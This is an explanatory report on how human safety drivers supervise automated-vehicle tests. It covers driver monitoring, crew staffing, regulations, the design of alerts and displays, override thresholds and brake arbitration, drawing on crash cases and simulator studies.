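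A camera that tracks the driver's eyes can detect deliberate distraction and some kinds of drowsiness. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends that every company monitor and record its drivers. Depending on the system under test, an alarm should warn drivers when they become less alert, look away from the road or move their hands too far from the wheel. If there is no live alarm, the company should review recordings periodically. The monitoring equipment should be mature technology.

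The Tempe crash offers a way to estimate how much a live alarm would help. The driver's last downward glance began 6 seconds before impact. An alarm 3 seconds into that glance would have given her about 1.6 seconds to look up, understand the situation and press the brake in time to stop. An alarm after 2 seconds would have given her 2.6 seconds. On average, Gold and colleagues' distracted drivers would have been too slow with the later alarm but fast enough with the earlier one.

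An earlier response by the company would have helped more. The driver had already taken several long glances down, so a supervisor who received live alerts could have ended the test before the car reached Herzberg. Recordings and alerts give this protection only if someone watches them and acts in time.

Reminders kept the Volvo drivers' eyes on the road, but many of those who crashed were looking at the obstacle. A camera that measures only gaze would have rated their attention as good. Favaro and colleagues accept this limit and cite research that favors assessing whether drivers understand the need to act, not just whether they are looking ahead or holding the wheel.

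Gaze data may be more useful over a longer period. Most of the Volvo drivers who crashed had been relatively inattentive beforehand. A company could look for drivers whose attention declines over a drive or several weeks, then rest or retrain them before a failure. The Volvo finding comes from one set of experiments, so a company would need to check that inattention also predicts late responses among its own drivers.

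### A second person in the car

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends two-person crews in early testing so that the driver can focus on safety while the other person watches the system. Each person should have clearly defined tasks, and either should feel free to raise a concern.

A colleague in the passenger seat can take notes, notice that the driver is drowsy, discourage phone use and take the next turn at the wheel. None of this requires split-second timing. Catching a failure the driver has missed is much harder, because the colleague usually has to warn the driver and wait for a response.

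If the car silently fails to brake at 30 mph, the second crew member has only about 0.3 seconds to notice and call out, assuming the driver responds to a shout as fast as Google's test drivers responded to an alert. At 45 mph, the crew member has about 1.0 second.

A colleague is more likely to warn the driver in time when a hazard is visible from far away and there is no reason to wait for the car to react. In Tempe, a colleague who started watching the road at the end of the curve would have had about 1.6 seconds to spot Herzberg and shout, if the driver had then responded equally fast. But the driver was looking down and might have taken longer. If the colleague had been typing a note at that moment, neither person would have been watching the road.

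A second person can also make the first less careful. Psychologists use "diffusion of responsibility" to describe people's tendency to do less when others could also act. As an invented example, suppose a driver working alone misses 2% of failures, and a colleague catches half of those in time. The crew then misses 1%. But if the driver relaxes in company and starts to miss 4%, the crew misses 2%, the same as the driver alone. In general, if the colleague misses a fraction s of the failures that the driver misses, adding the colleague helps only if the driver's own miss rate rises by less than a factor of 1/s.

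Clear roles are a sensible precaution against this. The case for a second person is still based mainly on judgment and on investigators' conclusions about the Tempe crash, rather than on a comparison of miss rates for one- and two-person crews.

The timing of the move from two-person crews to a single driver is also a problem. The consortium recommends two-person crews for early testing, yet it warns that drivers have to stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer. If Koopman and Osyk are right, a company that removes the second person because the car has improved may be weakening supervision just as it enters the valley of degraded supervision.

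A second person also costs the most when the software is mature, because companies drive more miles as it improves. California requires 50,000 supervised miles before driverless testing, which take about 420 shifts at 120 miles per shift. Adding a second person to those shifts would take less than two years of one employee's work, at 250 shifts a year. At the same rates, Waymo's 2.7 million supervised miles in San Francisco in 2021 would take 22,500 shifts, and a second person in every car would add about 90 years of work. A company under financial pressure can save money by removing the second person without any immediate increase in crashes, because most shifts would have ended safely anyway.

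### Pressure on the driver

Even an alert, skilled driver may hesitate if the employer's instructions conflict. Chu and colleagues interviewed drivers who supervised Level 4 cars. These cars issued no requests to take over, so the drivers had to judge the risk continuously and take control before the situation became dangerous.

Chu and colleagues found tension between what companies wanted and what drivers were inclined to do when control passed between car and driver. They also found that responsibility was often unclear, and that drivers bore risks created by decisions others had made earlier in development.

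Training can't resolve the conflict between letting the software continue and stepping in early. A company that criticizes unnecessary takeovers teaches its drivers to wait, and at city speeds a half-second delay uses up much of the time available. Argo AI's "no heroes" policy told drivers that stepping in early came first. Such a policy works only if managers don't penalize drivers for doing so.

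The interviews show that these pressures exist, but not how common they are. Chu and colleagues found participants through professional communities, social platforms and personal contacts, and nine of the 26 had left their jobs. The study also did not measure how often these drivers missed failures.

### What rules and guidance require

California has the most specific binding rules considered here, and adopted the current version on April 28, 2026. Under California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a test driver must know the system's limits and must have held a license for the previous three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured or killed someone. A drunk-driving conviction in the previous ten years disqualifies an applicant. The sections on test drivers limit working hours only for people who supervise heavy trucks.

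The manufacturer must send the DMV an outline of its training program. The program must cover the ADS, defensive driving with practice in recovering from hazardous situations, and instruction suited to the driver's experience and the system's maturity. The California Code of Regulations (2014) contained the same three elements. The manufacturer certifies that each driver has completed the program, but the test-driver sections do not require it to measure how quickly or how often its drivers catch failures.

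One requirement nearly addresses the problem of drivers who look without understanding what they see. It requires the driver to have "situational awareness" of the system and its surroundings, or to be actively monitoring the vehicle and able to take over immediately. Because of the "or," a driver who watches closely but misreads the situation could arguably comply.

In some respects, California requires more of people who drive test vehicles remotely than of test drivers in the car. A remote driver's training must include assessments of readiness for each type of task, and the manufacturer must explain how it will reduce fatigue. The sections on in-car test drivers contain neither requirement.

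Manufacturers must now also submit a safety case for testing with a driver. A company could offer its drivers' miss rates as evidence, but the DMV's list of core elements does not include them. The new reporting rules focus on vehicle measures such as system failures and hard braking, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

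The United Kingdom legally requires a trial to have a safety driver who is "ready, able and willing" to resume control, as the government restated in *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). A code gives more detailed guidance. Companies don't need a permit to run trials under the code, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Vehicles Trialling*.

The November 2023 edition of the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* recommended that companies consider how to measure their safety drivers' performance. It also advised them to monitor drivers' situational awareness, prevent fatigue and consider using a second driver. The code isn't law, but failing to follow it may affect a company's liability in court. The department revised the code on June 24, 2026, to simplify and clarify its safety driver requirements, according to the update history in the department's *Trialling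 automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019).

The industry standards are voluntary. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), a revision of J3018, added material from the consortium's code and became a recommended practice instead of an information report. SAE International advises companies to pair novices with experienced testers, but it excluded collecting data on drivers' performance from the document's scope for legal and risk-management reasons.

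BSI's *PAS 1884* (2021), a British standards document, gives guidance on selecting, training and monitoring safety drivers, including skills tests and refresher training. Its companion, PAS 1881, sets requirements for a trial's safety case. The current edition of PAS 1881, BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), also covers how a company can show that drivers' overrides are dependable enough to count as a safety measure.

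| Document | Binding? | Measured driver performance |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium code (2019) | No | Recommends written tests and driving assessments |
| SAE International, J3018 (2020) | No | Leaves performance data out of scope |
| BSI, PAS 1884 (2021) | No | Gives guidance on skills testing |
| California DMV test-driver rules (2026) | Yes | Require certified training, not measured performance |
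| Department for Transport code (2023 edition) | No, but a ready driver is a legal requirement | Recommends considering how to measure it |

In December 2021, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited how Argo AI selected, trained and oversaw its test drivers. Such an audit can show that a company follows its procedures, but not that its drivers catch failures in time.

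### Measuring drivers at work

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium advises companies never to inject faults on public roads. This protects other road users, but it also keeps companies from testing drivers there with rare, unannounced failures, which would best show how drivers perform after months of reliable driving.

A company can still learn from failures that occur alone. Under the 2023 edition of the UK code, a test vehicle's data recorder should log the driver's interventions and their timing, along with speed, braking and sensor data. Engineers could use these records to calculate how much time was left before the last chance to brake when the driver intervened. If a driver's usual margin shrinks from 0.8 to 0.3 seconds over several months, the company has a warning before anyone crashes. Engineers would also have to count failures that drivers missed but that caused no harm,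 or the average would include only successful interventions.

These records could also be used against the company after a crash. A company that knows its drivers respond too late in 5% of failures would have to explain why it kept testing, while one that never measured the rate could still point to its training certificates. Regulators could remove much of the advantage of not measuring by requiring the measurement for a testing permit.

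## What should the car tell the driver, and when?

Even a rested, well-trained safety driver usually has to work out from the car's motion that the ADS has missed something. The car can help by giving the driver information earlier. The table ranks four kinds of signal by how useful they are to the safety driver.

| Signal | What the driver learns | Does it help in a silent failure? |
|---|---|---|
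| Steady display of detected objects and the planned path | What the ADS has found and what it is about to do | Yes, if the driver compares the display with the road |
| Low-confidence warning | The ADS is unsure of its surroundings | Only if the error comes with uncertainty |
| Takeover request | The driver must take control | No, because the ADS has not detected a problem |
| Fault alarm | A component has failed | No, because the components are working |

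For someone reading in a Level 3 car, the takeover request would come first.

Developers have often neglected these signals in vehicles with supervisors. For *Aiding Automated Shuttles with Their Driving Tasks as an On-Board Operator*, Schrank, Kettwich and Oehl (2024) interviewed nine operators from three automated-shuttle projects in and around Hamburg. Many such projects treat the operator as temporary, and some add one only after work has begun, so developers generally hadn't designed the controls and displays around the operator's needs. The operators' ratings varied widely between projects. One of the main shortcomings was that operators couldn't easily tell what state the system was in.

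### Seeing the plan before the car acts

In the earlier braking examples, the driver could begin to respond only when the car failed to brake. If a display showed the path and speed that the ADS plans for the next 3 seconds, the driver could notice up to 3 seconds before braking should start that the plan doesn't include it. The time available to respond would grow from 1.4 to as much as 4.4 seconds at 30 mph, and from 2.1 to as much as 5.1 seconds at 45 mph.

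This gain is an upper limit. A working ADS would have to detect the obstacle from about 70 meters away at 30 mph and 128 meters at 45 mph. Otherwise, the absence of braking from the plan would not indicate a fault. The driver would also have to look at the display at the right moment and notice that the plan doesn't include braking.

Object displays and path displays reveal different errors. If the ADS fails to detect a pedestrian, an object display shows no box around that person. In Tempe, the ADS detected Herzberg but predicted her movement wrongly, so an object display would probably have shown a box around her and reassured the driver. A path display would have shown the car continuing through the place she was walking toward.

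One simulator experiment shows how much a path display can help. The researchers analyzed data from 44 employees of a carmaker, who supervised an automated car on an expressway with their hands off the wheel. One group had a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's forward view. It continuously marked where the car would be in one, two and three seconds. The other group's display showed an arrow only when the planned path changed.

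After about 20 minutes, the car failed to detect an object in its lane. Of the drivers with the continuous display, 19 of 21 avoided it, compared with 13 of 23 in the other group. Drivers with the display also took over the steering earlier, on average 3.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 2.0 seconds for the others. The extra 1.1 seconds is as much time as the driver in the 30 mph example had in total after allowing for brake lag. But each driver faced only one such failure, so the benefit might fade as drivers get used to the display.

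Wang and colleagues compared four head-up displays in a simulator, assigning each of 48 drivers to one. One display showed nothing extra, one put colored boxes around detected objects, one drew the planned path 3 to 5 seconds ahead, and one combined the boxes and the path. Each driver faced six silent failures, in which a box was missing, the path led into the hazard, or both.

Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their situation awareness about 0.6 points higher than drivers with no display (the average rating was 5.2). They also rated it about 0.45 points higher than drivers who saw both the boxes and the path, which suggests that the combined display was too cluttered. The two displays that included the path raised trust instead, by 16 and 21 points, where scores ranged from 0 to 91. More trust isn't necessarily good for a supervisor, since the Volvo drivers who trusted the car most were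 the ones who hit the obstacle.

Drivers took over in about 85% of the failures, and the displays had no significant direct effect on whether they did. In the researchers' statistical model, the displays helped only indirectly, by raising awareness. Only 12 drivers used each display, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also counted a takeover as successful once the driver turned the wheel or pressed the brake far enough, and then skipped the rest of the event. Drivers took over with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare, which is barely enough to stop from 30 mph.

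The two experiments support showing the driver some information about what the ADS is doing, and they suggest keeping the display simple. They don't settle whether objects or the path should come first.

### Keeping the driver's eyes on the road

A display helps only when the driver looks at it, which means looking away from the road. At 30 mph, during a one-second glance at a screen, the car travels 13 of the 19 meters between the normal braking point and the last chance to stop. In the simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, people looked longer at the in-car display, a 10-inch tablet, during automated driving. It showed the road type, the speed limit, upcoming events and a rating of the car's perception as excellent, medium or poor. A safety driver needs little of this from moment to moment.

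A head-up display keeps the driver's eyes closer to the road, but it can draw attention to the objects it marks with boxes when the danger is an object it hasn't marked. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites an experiment by Currano and colleagues in which the benefit of a head-up display depended on the complexity of the scene and the driver's behavior. In a two-person crew, the driver could have a simple display of the car's path while the colleague watches a more detailed one.

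The car could also convey its plan by touch. *Embodied Supervision* (2024) proposes that the supervisor rest a hand on a control that moves with the automation's commands. Since a command comes slightly before the vehicle responds, the supervisor might anticipate the motion. A steering wheel that turns with the ADS already works this way for a driver who holds it. But if the ADS fails to detect an obstacle, it sends no new command and the wheel doesn't move. This may be one reason holding the wheel did not make the Volvo drivers respond sooner.

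### Warnings of low confidence

An ADS can estimate its confidence in what it has detected and warn the driver when that confidence falls. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) cites research showing that such information can add to people's workload, and that messages of low confidence reduce drivers' trust and make the system less usable. A company testing cars might welcome lower trust, though a company selling them would see it as a drawback.

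The greater danger is that drivers will treat the absence of a warning as proof that nothing is wrong. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) had 24 people monitor video from three to nine automated vehicles at a time and decide which ones needed help. Participants intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle's message included a request for help, and held back 94% of the time when it didn't.

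The border of each video also turned amber once the vehicle had been stationary for 10 seconds. Without this alert, participants intervened more often, both when the vehicle needed help and when it didn't. Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more problems. The amber border seems to have reassured participants that the vehicle had recognized its situation.

Bogg and Birrell suggest that the vehicle confirm when it is working as expected and send no message when its confidence is low. That might help with a stopped vehicle, but in a silent failure the software can be wrong with high confidence, and the vehicle would keep sending the confirmation. Their participants also judged stationary vehicles, so they had much more time than a safety driver has.

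A low-confidence warning can also come too late or not at all. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in conditions such as glare, fog and dust. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system failed to detect that its cameras were impaired, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla found that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

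In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* to explain a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also requested any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognize that they had to intervene. NHTSA noted that drivers in nine crashes may not have known that the system was impaired.

### Sound, vibration and timing

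A driver who is looking elsewhere can miss a warning that appears only on a screen. Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis found that people took over sooner after a sound or a vibration than after a purely visual request or none. Drivers can hear a sound wherever they are looking, and they can feel a vibration if they are touching the seat or wheel.

Getting the driver's attention is only the first step, though. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) recorded 466 takeovers by 57 people in a simulator. Participants worked on a memory task until three beeps and a text message signalled them to take over, 7 seconds before the car would have reached a crash on the road ahead. They then had to press a button and change lanes.

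The researchers tested whether situation awareness or spare capacity better predicted drivers' performance. Spare capacity is a driver's ability to handle a task minus its demands. They first predicted each person's performance from traits such as age and driving experience, then added measures of awareness or spare capacity to see how much the prediction error fell.

| Prediction | Reduction in error from awareness | Reduction in error from spare capacity |
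|---|---|---|
| Time to press the button | 9% | 3% (not significant) |
| Time to look at the road | 10% | 1% (not significant) |
| Time to first conscious control input | 6% | 12% |
| Driver's own rating of the risk | 13% | 26% |

Awareness mattered more for quick first reactions, and people's alertness before the request best predicted how soon they pressed the button. Spare capacity mattered more for how long they took to start driving. This suggests that an urgent alert should be simple, because a driver who has to read a message has less capacity left for the road. But everyone received the same alert, so the experiment did not test whether a simpler one works better.

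The experiment also gives a reason not to set the timing of warnings by asking drivers what they want. How much more or less time participants wanted depended mainly on traits such as gender, patience and driving experience. Adding awareness or spare capacity did not significantly improve the prediction of how much time they wanted.

*Considering human/machine interactions* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf) cites research suggesting that 8 to 10 seconds is enough for a comfortable takeover. An alarm for an obstacle that the ADS has missed will usually leave far less time, so it should signal one action that the driver has already practiced, such as braking.

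Such an alarm has to come from a detector separate from the ADS, like the Volvo collision warning that Uber had switched off. An earlier alarm gives the driver more time but relies on a less certain prediction, because a pedestrian who seems about to step into the road often stops at the curb.

### Why an accurate alarm is usually false

When failures are rare, even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a test car must respond to 1,200 situations per shift and gets one in 10,000 dangerously wrong. A separate detector catches 99% of these failures and gives a false alarm in 1% of the situations that the ADS handles correctly.

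The driver hears about 12 false alarms per shift and a real one about every eight shifts, so there are roughly 100 false alarms for every real one. The share of alarms that are real is

real share = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of situations in which the ADS fails, h is the share of failures that the detector catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. Here the result is about 1%. If the ADS becomes 10 times more reliable and the detector stays the same, it falls to 0.1%.

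Engineers can set the detector to sound only when the evidence of danger is strong. Suppose this stricter version gives a false alarm in one of 10,000 correctly handled situations but catches only 80% of failures.

| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms | Real share at 1 failure in 10,000 | Real share at 1 failure in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99% | 12 per shift | 1% | 0.1% |
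| Strict | 80% | 1 every 8 shifts | 44% | 7% |

Drivers are more likely to believe the strict detector, but it misses one failure in five. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that when dangerous events are rare, safety drivers learn, consciously or not, that signs of danger may well be false alarms. A driver who takes half a second to check whether an alarm is real uses almost half of the 1.1 seconds available at 30 mph.

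They also point out that engineers first fix the failures that drivers notice most easily, so the remaining ones tend to be harder to catch. As the ADS improves, the driver therefore needs the alarm more but has less reason to trust it.

A company can give warnings in two stages to get some of the benefit of both detectors. The sensitive one could trigger a quiet cue, such as a brief vibration, to get the driver to look at the road and hold a foot over the brake. The strict one could trigger a loud alarm that means "brake." A false quiet cue does little harm, but a false alarm could make the driver brake hard in front of another car. Drivers might still learn to ignore the quiet cue after feeling it a dozen times a shift, so a company would have to test whether they keep responding.

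### When the car tries to recover by itself

Tesla has recently changed what its software does in situations where it once demanded that the driver take over immediately. Electrek's *Tesla releases FSD v14, first major update in a year* (2025) reported that version 14 began reaching customers in October 2025. Version 14's release notes, reproduced in Tesla Oracle's *Watch Tesla FSD v14.1.4 and v14.1.3 back up to give room*, mention managing system faults and recovering from degraded operation.

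Earlier versions of Tesla's driving software responded to certain errors by immediately handing control to the driver and shutting down. A recent version 14 build keeps trying to recover instead, according to *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’* (Hurd, 2026). This feature, called "Take Over Immediately" Recovery, activated twice on a drive from Los Angeles to New York in January 2026. The software recovered both times, so the car completed the trip without a human takeover.

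When part of an automated driving system fails, it is often safer for the system to keep driving than to shut down. Drivers needed an average of 2.7 seconds to take over in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, and a car at 65 mph travels about 79 meters in that time. Having a partly working system steer over that distance is better than having nobody steer.

If the car detects an error but stays quiet while it tries to recover, the failure is silent to the driver, who loses the time that an immediate alert would have given. If the alert sounds at once but the car usually recovers, the driver learns that the problem behind the car's most urgent alert tends to resolve itself. The alert then feels like a false alarm, even though there was a real error each time.

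Two successful recoveries in two attempts are also too few to show how often recovery fails. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as 78%. Hurd reports that the feature reduces disengagements, so disengagement counts become a poorer measure of how often the software has problems. A company testing such a feature should therefore count every recovery attempt as well as every takeover.

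In September 2026, Tesla added a feature that acts before it alerts the driver. It can turn on FSD during manual driving to avoid an imminent crash, or when the driver seems inattentive or has apparently switched FSD off by accident. After the danger has passed, the car sounds a chime and returns control to the driver, according to Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026). Acting first suits emergencies that leave the driver no time to respond to a warning, but it makes false detections more serious because the car moves before the driver can judge whether the danger is real. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving will now overtake manual driving to avoid disaster* (2026) noted that when the rollout began, Tesla had not published how often it expected the feature to intervene or how it would handle false positives.

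## How should the car give way when the driver brakes, steers or presses a button?

An override is a brake, steering, accelerator or button input that takes precedence over the ADS's command. It should feel immediate to the driver, but the car has to complete four steps:

1. Sense the input, for example from the movement of the brake pedal.
2. Decide whether the driver meant it.
3. Release the ADS's command to the brakes, the steering or both.
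4. Confirm to the driver who now controls what.

A mistake at any step can undo a good decision by the driver. If the car mistakes a deliberate push on the wheel for an accidental one, the driver has to fight the steering motor. If it makes the opposite mistake, the ADS switches off when nobody is ready to drive. If the driver brakes with no hands on the wheel and the car also releases the steering, nobody is steering.

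The steps also take time. In the earlier 30 mph example, the car hits the obstacle at about 10 mph if the brakes take hold a tenth of a second too late, and at about 15 mph if the delay is two tenths. Production cars can be quick enough, since the automation in Wang and Zhou's recordings typically disengaged within a tenth of a second of the driver's input.

### Telling a deliberate input from an accident

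A pothole can jerk the steering wheel, a knee can brush it, and a resting hand pulls on it slightly. The car therefore measures the torque, or turning force, that the driver applies and treats it as an override only above a threshold.

The figures in this table are invented, but they show how engineers have to balance making the car give way quickly against preventing accidental overrides. In this example, a driver's push on the wheel grows by 20 newton-meters (N·m) per second and a shift covers 120 miles.

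| Threshold | Delay before the override | Distance covered at 45 mph | Accidental overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 N·m | 0.10 s | 2 m | About 1 per shift |
| 4 N·m | 0.20 s | 4 m | 1 every 42 shifts |
| 2 N·m, held for 0.15 s | 0.25 s | 5 m | 1 every 167 shifts |

A minimum duration filters out potholes well because a jolt is short and a deliberate turn is not. It also delays every genuine override.

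If the threshold is high, the ADS may also treat a push below it as a disturbance, like a gust of wind, and steer against the driver. When the driver pushes hard enough to cross the threshold, the opposing force disappears, and the driver's hands can swing the wheel farther than intended.

Each control needs its own threshold because accidental and missed inputs have different consequences.

| Control | Sensible design | How it can fail |
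|---|---|---|
| Brake pedal | Respond to a light press | A hovering foot ends the test by accident |
| Steering wheel | Require a moderate torque for a short time | A bump switches the ADS off, or the driver has to fight it |
| Accelerator | Require a firm press and a driver who is holding the wheel and watching the road | A slumped foot switches the ADS off |
| Stop button | Put it within easy reach, with a guard against knocks | An elbow presses it, or the car ignores a hurried press |
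| Seat belt | Treat unbuckling as a reason to alert the driver | The ADS switches off as the driver leaves the seat |

The brake pedal should have the lowest threshold for returning control to the driver. If a safety driver with both hands on the wheel brushes the pedal by accident, the company usually loses only a few minutes of testing, but a car that doesn't respond to a light press may keep accelerating toward a pedestrian the driver has just seen.

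A test car can detect a press of the brake pedal from the pedal's travel or from pressure in the brake lines. Travel usually gives the earlier signal, because the pedal moves before much pressure builds. Pressure shows how hard the brakes are working, but it also rises when the ADS brakes through the same lines, so on its own it can't show whether a person pressed the pedal. In some cars the pedal also moves when the ADS brakes, so engineers need a sensor that measures the force of the driver's foot.

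Requiring a double or long press on a stop button prevents accidental presses, but a frightened person may press once and let go. A raised collar around the button gives some of the same protection without adding a delay. Engineers also have to decide whether the button stops the car or only switches off the ADS, which leaves the driver to brake.

Unbuckling the seat belt suggests that the driver is about to become unavailable rather than that they want to take over, so it is a bad time for the car to hand over control.

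### Which controls drivers reach for

Drivers may not override the car with the control that engineers intended. For *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?* (2024), Muslim, Abe and colleagues put 23 researchers from the Japan Automobile Research Institute in a simulated Level 3 car. The car drove at up to 40 km/h (25 mph) along a two-lane street until it reached a stopped vehicle blocking its lane. It then overtook in the oncoming lane, waiting first if it judged the gap in traffic too short.

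Participants could switch off the automation by pressing a button on the steering wheel, turning the wheel, or pressing the brake or accelerator. They knew the car would not ask them to take over. The researchers had designed it to handle every scenario safely but had not told them so.

Participants each went through 12 scenarios, for a total of 276 overtakes, and intervened in 57 of them. Each time, they pressed the brake and took hold of the steering wheel, and nobody used the button.

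This result supports making the brake and steering wheel the main way to override the system, and treating use of both together as clear evidence that the driver intends to take over. A button can be a useful addition, but a company shouldn't count on a driver to find it in an emergency.

The setting partly explains which controls participants used. About half of the interventions came as the car approached the stopped vehicle, where a driver taking over would have to slow down and then steer around it. A driver on an empty freeway might use the button instead. The participants were also all experts in vehicles or human behavior. Muslim and colleagues do not report which input reached the car first.

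The interventions show why an override has to work even when the ADS has classified its own plan as safe. Participants intervened in 34 of the 92 overtakes with a distant oncoming vehicle, compared with 15 of 92 when oncoming traffic was close and 8 of 92 when the road was clear. They worried that the car had not detected the distant vehicle. In this experiment it had, but they would have seen no difference if it had missed the vehicle without warning them.

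Participants also reported 108 occasions when they wanted to intervene but didn't, almost twice the number of times they intervened. An awkward or unpredictable override could make people hesitate more.

### When the driver and the computer both brake

Arbitration is the rule a car uses to combine conflicting commands. The Volvo in the Tempe crash had no such rule for commands from the ADS and the automatic emergency braking (AEB) system.

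Suppose a car traveling at 30 mph is 12 meters from an obstacle. The automatic emergency braking (AEB) system commands 8 m/s² of braking, while the driver presses the pedal only hard enough for 3 m/s², close to the median peak in the takeovers that Wang and Zhou reviewed. If the brakes act immediately, whether the car stops in time depends on its rule for handling the difference between the two.

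| Rule | Braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's demand always wins | 3 m/s² | The car hits the obstacle at 23 mph |
| The car averages the demands | 5.5 m/s² | The car hits the obstacle at 15 mph |
| The larger demand wins | 8 m/s² | The car stops just short |
| The car adds the demands | As much as the tires allow | The car stops just short |

Adding the demands works here but causes trouble in ordinary driving. If the driver and the ADS both brake at 3 m/s² for a red light, the car brakes at 6 m/s², and the vehicle behind may hit it.

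The usual safe rule is to apply the larger of the driver's and the computer's braking demands, because either can then make up for the other's failure to brake. The driver can always add braking and can't weaken an emergency stop by pressing too gently. Pressing the brake should also cut power to the wheels, so that the brakes don't have to work against the motor.

The rule doesn't protect against unnecessary braking. If the ADS brakes hard for a hazard that doesn't exist, the driver can't cancel the braking by pressing the brake pedal. The driver needs another control, such as the accelerator or an off switch, and can press either of these by accident.

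Engineers must also decide what happens when the driver lifts off the brake. A driver might brake for a pedestrian the ADS has missed, then release the pedal slightly. If the ADS then regains control of the speed, it may accelerate toward the pedestrian. A test car should therefore stay under manual speed control until the driver deliberately turns the ADS back on.

Steering needs a different rule because it has a direction. If the ADS steers left around an obstacle and the driver steers right, averaging the commands sends the car straight into it. One command has to take priority, and in a test car it should be the driver's, because the driver's job is to correct the ADS.

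### Who steers after the driver brakes?

When a driver brakes, the car can switch off the whole ADS or release only the speed control and keep steering. Both designs can mislead the driver about what the car is doing, a problem called mode confusion.

Full disengagement is dangerous if the driver brakes and assumes that the car is still steering. A driver may have learned to expect this from using another car or an earlier version of the software. On a straight road, a car can stay in its lane for several seconds with nobody steering, so the driver may not notice the mistake until the road bends.

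If the steering motor releases the wheel in a curve and the wheel returns to center, the car can leave its lane quickly. A car 2 meters wide, traveling at 45 mph in the center of a 12-foot lane around a curve with a radius of 300 meters, would cross the lane marking after about 22 meters, or a little over a second. Braking comfortably at 3 m/s², it would need 67 meters to stop.

With partial release, the car keeps steering while the driver controls its speed. This protects a driver whose hands are off the wheel, but a driver who thinks braking has switched off the whole system may be surprised when the wheel resists. If the driver braked because the ADS had misread the road, the ADS may still be steering based on the same error.

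Regulators accept driver-assistance systems that release either speed or steering and keep control of the other. Under UN Regulation 171, a Level 2 system that does this temporarily drops to Level 1. The driver has to supervise at both levels, but has more to do at Level 1.

Full disengagement is simpler for a safety driver who keeps both hands on the wheel, because pressing the brake always means that the person is driving. If the car can't confirm that the driver is holding the wheel, it is safer for the car to apply the driver's braking at once, keep steering, and sound an alert until the driver takes hold.

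### The sleeping driver who switched the car off

If a car treats any touch of the accelerator as an override, a driver can turn off the self-driving software by accident. This reportedly happened in June 2018 in a Waymo test minivan, a Chrysler Pacifica, on a freeway near the company's office in Mountain View, California. The only safety driver aboard seemed to fall asleep after about an hour and touched the accelerator, which turned off the software, and the minivan crashed, according to Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep*.

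A bell signaled that the minivan was now in manual mode, and the minivan gave another audio alert. The driver was asleep and responded to neither, and the minivan hit the highway median. Nobody was hurt. The driver woke up, turned around and drove back to the office.

Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Self-Driving Car Crashed After Driver Dozed Off Back In June* and Quartz both relied on reporting by the technology news site The Information. The accounts of the driver falling asleep and touching the pedal come from unnamed people, some of whom said they had seen video from the car. Waymo reported moderate damage to the tire and bumper, so the crash is not in doubt. The company told The Information that it was constantly improving its practices, including those for driver attentiveness.

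If the account is right, the car correctly sensed the driver's foot but wrongly treated the touch as deliberate, and so released the steering to someone who was asleep. Its alerts were accurate but didn't help, because they sounded after the ADS had stopped driving. A car that kept steering until the driver responded could have stayed in its lane.

Afterward, Waymo put two safety drivers in its cars on night shifts. The second driver might wake the first, but at freeway speed may have only a second or two before an unsteered car leaves its lane. Making the software ignore the accelerator unless the driver is awake would address the cause more directly.

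### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 contains detailed rules for overriding a Level 3 system. It covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h (81 mph) on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. It took effect on January 22, 2021, and the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it. The regulation applies to the approval of production vehicles, but it is also a useful model for designing test cars.

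The table gives the main override rules in the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) version of the regulation. The regulation's term for a takeover request is a "transition demand."

| What the driver does | How the car must respond |
|---|---|
| Steers while holding the wheel, with enough force for long enough | Gives up the steering and switches the system off |
| Brakes harder than the system, holding the wheel | Follows the driver's braking and switches the system off |
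| Brakes harder than the system, hands off the wheel | Follows the driver's braking, issues a takeover request and keeps steering |
| Presses the accelerator | May follow it, and issues a takeover request; the override switches the system off only if the driver is holding the wheel |
| Uses the off switch | Switches the system off, after ensuring that the driver is in control of the steering |
| Uses the turn signal | Issues a takeover request |
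| Unbuckles the seat belt, or leaves the seat for more than a second | Issues a takeover request |

Pedal and turn-signal inputs must exceed a threshold before they trigger a takeover request. The off switch must also guard against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press, a long press or two simultaneous inputs.

These rules apply the larger-demand principle to braking and largely settle who steers. If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car brakes immediately and keeps steering. If the driver doesn't respond to the takeover request, the car waits at least 10 seconds and then begins slowing to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s².

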